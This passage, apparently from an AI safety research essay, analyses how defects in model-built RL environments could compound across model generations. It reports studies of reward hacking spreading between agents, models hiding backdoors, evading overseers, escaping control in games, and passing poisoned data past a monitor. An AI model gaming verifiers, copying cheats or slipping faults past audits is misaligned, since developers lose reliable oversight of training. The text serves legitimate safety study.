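### A recurrence with assumed numbers

A simple model shows when inherited defects would accumulate. Let $h_n$ be the share of defective environments in generation $n$, and suppose that

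$$h_{n+1}=a+b(1-c)\,h_n .$$

Here $a$ is the share of defects that are newly introduced and get past the checks. Each defective environment leads to $b$ new ones in the next generation, through copied code or the builder's habits. The checks catch a share $c$ of these. The value of $b$ can exceed 1, because one mistake in shared code can affect many new environments.

Take $a=0.02$ and $b=1.5$, and start with no defects. These values are assumed, as are the two values of $c$ in the table.

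| Generation | Defective, if checks catch half | Defective, if checks catch a fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 14.9% |
| 6 | 6.6% | 19.9% |

When the checks catch half, each inherited defect leaves 0.75 of a defect behind, and the share levels off at

$$h^{*}=\frac{a}{1-b(1-c)}=\frac{0.02}{0.25}=8\%.$$

If the checks catch only a fifth of inherited defects, each defect leaves 1.2 in the next generation and the share keeps rising. The share levels off only if the checks catch more than $c=1-1/b$ of inherited defects, which is one third here. Just above that threshold, it levels off at a high value, reaching 20% if the checks catch 40% of inherited defects and 80% if they catch 35%.

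The two columns are hard to tell apart at first. In the second generation, an audit of 200 environments that caught every defect would find about seven in one case and nine in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer might need several generations to learn which case it was in, unless it recorded where each defect came from.

The formula also shows why better checking has a longer effect than a single cleanup. If a developer on the rising path removed every defect once and changed nothing else, the share would return to 14.9% within five generations. A lasting improvement requires a lower $b$ or a higher $c$. Besides repairing individual environments during its spring freeze, Anthropic rebuilt its shared software and review process, which could improve both $b$ and $c$.

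A widening gap would lower $c$ over time. Suppose the share of defective environments has settled at 8% with checks that catch half of inherited defects, and the catch rate then falls to 40%, 30% and 20% over three generations. The share rises to 9.2%, 11.7% and 16.0%. The first rise is only 1.2 percentage points, although the catch rate has already fallen by a fifth.

Real checks may do better than this. In EvoEnv, three reviews by a small model caught 88% of the faulty environments, and at that rate defects would accumulate only if each one led to more than eight others. But those reviews covered newly written environments. Inherited defects have already passed at least one round of checks, so a similar reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them.

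The model is also crude because it counts every defect equally, whereas Li and colleagues found that two repairs to a verifier could remove the same number of errors but lead to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. It eventually predicts a share of defects above 100%, which is impossible. Long before the share got that high, a successor would probably do honest work so badly that its developer would notice. A moderate share of defects that persists for many generations seems more likely than runaway growth.

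### Chains of gradually stronger models

Researchers had studied chains of supervision before models wrote RL environments. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which tested whether a strong model could learn from a weaker model's labels. They measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels}-\text{weak model}} .$$

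If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on true labels and 70% when trained on the weak model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A strong model that copied the weak model would have a PGR of 0.

On chess puzzles, where the model had to predict the best move, students recovered much of a small gap but little of a large one. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a chain in which the weak model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next. With two intermediate models, the largest students did considerably better than when they learned directly from the weakest model.

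The chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Of the three kinds of task, reward modelling is the closest to writing a verifier, because a reward model scores other models' work. Weak supervision also worked worst there, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap.

The study also found that students copied some of their supervisors' errors, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Larger students copied fewer errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, reward-modelling accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because the student began fitting the errors in the labels. Adding a training term that reinforced students' own confident answers reduced the copying. On language tasks with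 the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Errors that fade as students get larger would keep $b$ low. But these students imitated labels fixed in advance, and they gained nothing by finding a case that the supervisor would wrongly approve. RL rewards a student for finding such a case. Also, none of the models in the chain wrote an environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether a student's improved answers would have led to better verifiers.

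Later work leaves the same question open. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. The intermediate model gave some protection, but the final model still lost too much accuracy. In April 2026 Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), and outperformed human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. This is much better than the 2023 results, but the agents worked on a single step from one supervisor to one student.

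### Oversight across repeated gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a whole chain of oversight would succeed. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. As in chess, each player has an Elo rating, and the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{opponent}}-E_{\text{overseer}})/400}} .$$

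In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

Splitting a large gap in ability into small steps doesn't always help. Suppose each additional point of general ability adds one point of skill both as overseer and as target, and the final target is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. If overseer and target are evenly matched at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed 6% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps both succeed 58% of the time.

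A builder may have this kind of advantage when it can read the verifier's code and its successor can't, as in the hardening experiments. This gives a developer that wants to use smaller steps a reason to keep the code secret.

For a target 400 points stronger, Engels and colleagues estimated the success rate with the best number of steps in four games:

- 51.7% in Debate, where a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
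- 13.5% in Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden opponent.
- 10.0% in Backdoor Code, where one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it.
- 9.4% in Wargames, a role-played attempt to escape from an AI company.

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

Backdoor Code comes closest to checking an environment, and its detailed results are more encouraging than the 10% figure suggests. More capable attackers won more often because their backdoors were more likely to work. Working backdoors from more capable models were no more likely to escape notice than those from less capable ones. If the same were true of faults in verifiers, a wider capability gap would do less harm than the argument from search predicts. But the backdoors only had to get past automated tests and one reviewer,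 and many were obvious to people.

Engels and colleagues played each step separately and multiplied the results, assuming that their fitted trends would continue. This method leaves out the effect of inherited defects. If an overseer missed something in one step, the model that became the next overseer might have a related blind spot, making its own step more likely to fail. The attackers also deceived because they were instructed to, not because training had rewarded deception. However, the estimates may be too pessimistic in one respect, because a single lost game ends the chain, whereas a developer can survive a defective environment and repair it later.

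### Cheating that spreads without training

A fault can spread between models even when no weights change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected the wrong answer. An explicit rule forbade writing code to satisfy that test. An honest agent could report the test or submit correct code that failed it. In most of the 17 experiments, the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

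When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier code, labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Copying also depended on the label. In one experiment, it fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record explaining that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

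The wording of the task could also start the cheating. When single agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had no cheat to copy and whose instructions didn't explain how code was accepted. A builder that put a similar sentence into every prompt might encourage exploits even if its verifier had no mistakes, though Vaid tested only one kind of task.

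A defective environment that stays in use is much like an accepted cheat. A later builder may study it as an example, and its acceptance suggests that this is the standard to meet. In EvoEnv, for instance, the proposer sees environments that have left the pool. Keeping rejected examples may also be risky. A Luna reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

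The effect weakened when agents shared less context. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Roth and colleagues similarly found that once a model had cheated in a text game, it tended to cheat again if it kept a memory from one game to the next. These results suggest that a new model wouldn't pick up the habit from a brief handover, but might from a large archive of old code and records.

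Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so susceptibility depends on the model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and never trained a model on the results. It is still unknown whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a training set.

A model can get faulty training data past a check, at least when it is trying to. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned. Claude eventually produced data that did this and passed a screening monitor. The experiment doesn't show that a model would do this without instructions, or that such data would get past a developer's other defences. It also leaves open whether a model could do the same with training environments, because it tested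 only written training data.

### When a newer model audits old environments

The natural reply to the compounding argument is that a newer, more capable model can check the environments it inherits and should find faults that their builder missed. Claude Opus 5 did find exploits in environments that weaker models had already hardened at little cost. If every generation rechecked the old environments before anyone reused them, the catch rate $c$ could rise with capability and the share of defects could fall.

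The audit would work best for faults that the newer model can find. It would not remove exploits that only a more capable successor could find, so the developer would have to repeat it for each generation.

When an auditor reports an exploit, the developer can check the report by running the exploit, seeing whether the verifier rewards it, and examining the work. The developer has to trust the auditor more when it reports that an environment is clean, because there is no exploit to run. Suppose 10% of environments are defective and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of defects, about 1% of the environments it calls clean are defective. If it has learned to overlook these defects and catches only 20%, about 8% are defective, which is slightly below the 10% rate before the audit.

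The evidence on auditors is mixed. In Vaid's experiment, the same model that readily copied cheats rejected 171 of 172 of them as a reviewer. A model can therefore detect a cheat that it would commit itself, at least when the cheat is in a short program and reviewing is its only job. Larger projects are harder to audit. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports a test with 11 sabotaged AI safety codebases, in which the best AI auditor scored 0.77, meaning that it would rate a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a clean one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with AI help did slightly worse.

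A developer can measure an auditor's catch rate by planting defects. Roth and colleagues built environments with known exploits so that a program could detect when a model used one, and a similar method could show which faults an auditor reports. If the auditor found all 30 planted defects of one kind, the developer could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of that kind. The most informative defects to plant would be ones that had earned the auditor reward in its own training, because it may have learned to overlook them. The test doesn't measure the catch rate for kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant. It also has to look like ordinary work, since a model like Hacker-Opus may behave better when it recognises an evaluation.

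An auditor with a different base model, ideally from another developer, would be less likely to have inherited the builder's habits. It could still miss the same defects if both models learned from similar data. Rewarding the auditor for each confirmed exploit would also help, because even a model that only tried to maximize its score would then have a reason to look for faults. The auditor should not also write environments, because it could then raise its score by creating faults to find.

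Developers may also be able to ask a model what it has learned. The *Alignment Science Blog* describes "introspection adapters", extra training that gets a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. The method worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. Developers might use it to detect that a model has learned to exploit a certain kind of fault before they let that model audit anything, though they would need to test this use separately.

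A trustworthy audit of the current environments doesn't show that the next audit will be trustworthy. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about models that do safety research. If the next model will also do this research, a safety assessment has to estimate whether people will be able to judge that model's work well enough to assess its successor. Similarly, a developer would have to judge a new model as a builder and auditor of training environments as well as a finished product. A model might be safe to release to customers but too careless about faulty tests to write the next verifiers.

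### Greenblatt's forecast of a gradual change

How soon inherited defects could matter depends partly on how quickly models take over environment building from people. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt saw no reason to expect AI progress to accelerate suddenly once models could build good environments for themselves. He argued that models would help people build mediocre environments before they could build good ones alone, so the effect should arrive gradually. He accepted that models building their own environments could speed up progress, but didn't expect the effect to be very visible overall.

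He also reasoned that if engineers need a few days to create a new class of high-quality environments, a model might have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time before it could do this mostly alone. He roughly guessed that this was about three years away, and expected substantial gains from partial automation in the meantime.

Partial automation has since arrived much as he described. About a year after his forecast, Z.ai's agents were building environments for GLM-5.3. EvoEnv's small models wrote simple environments, while people at Anthropic still appear to be responsible for individual ones. None of this shows that models can already build high-quality environments mostly on their own, so his three-year guess remains untested.

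Overall progress may have been faster than Greenblatt expected. He thought it would continue at a fairly steady rate, but METR found it plausible that AI had doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic by July 2026. METR's estimate covers all the ways AI helps with research, so it doesn't isolate the effect of model-built environments.

If models took over the building of environments gradually, developers would have more chances to notice a rising share of defects, and each successor would be easier to check because it would differ less from the model before it. But there would be no clear date on which models took over. A person may still own an environment after models have written most of its code, its tests and the first review of both, and defects from those models can enter training while the developer still thinks of the environment as human-made.
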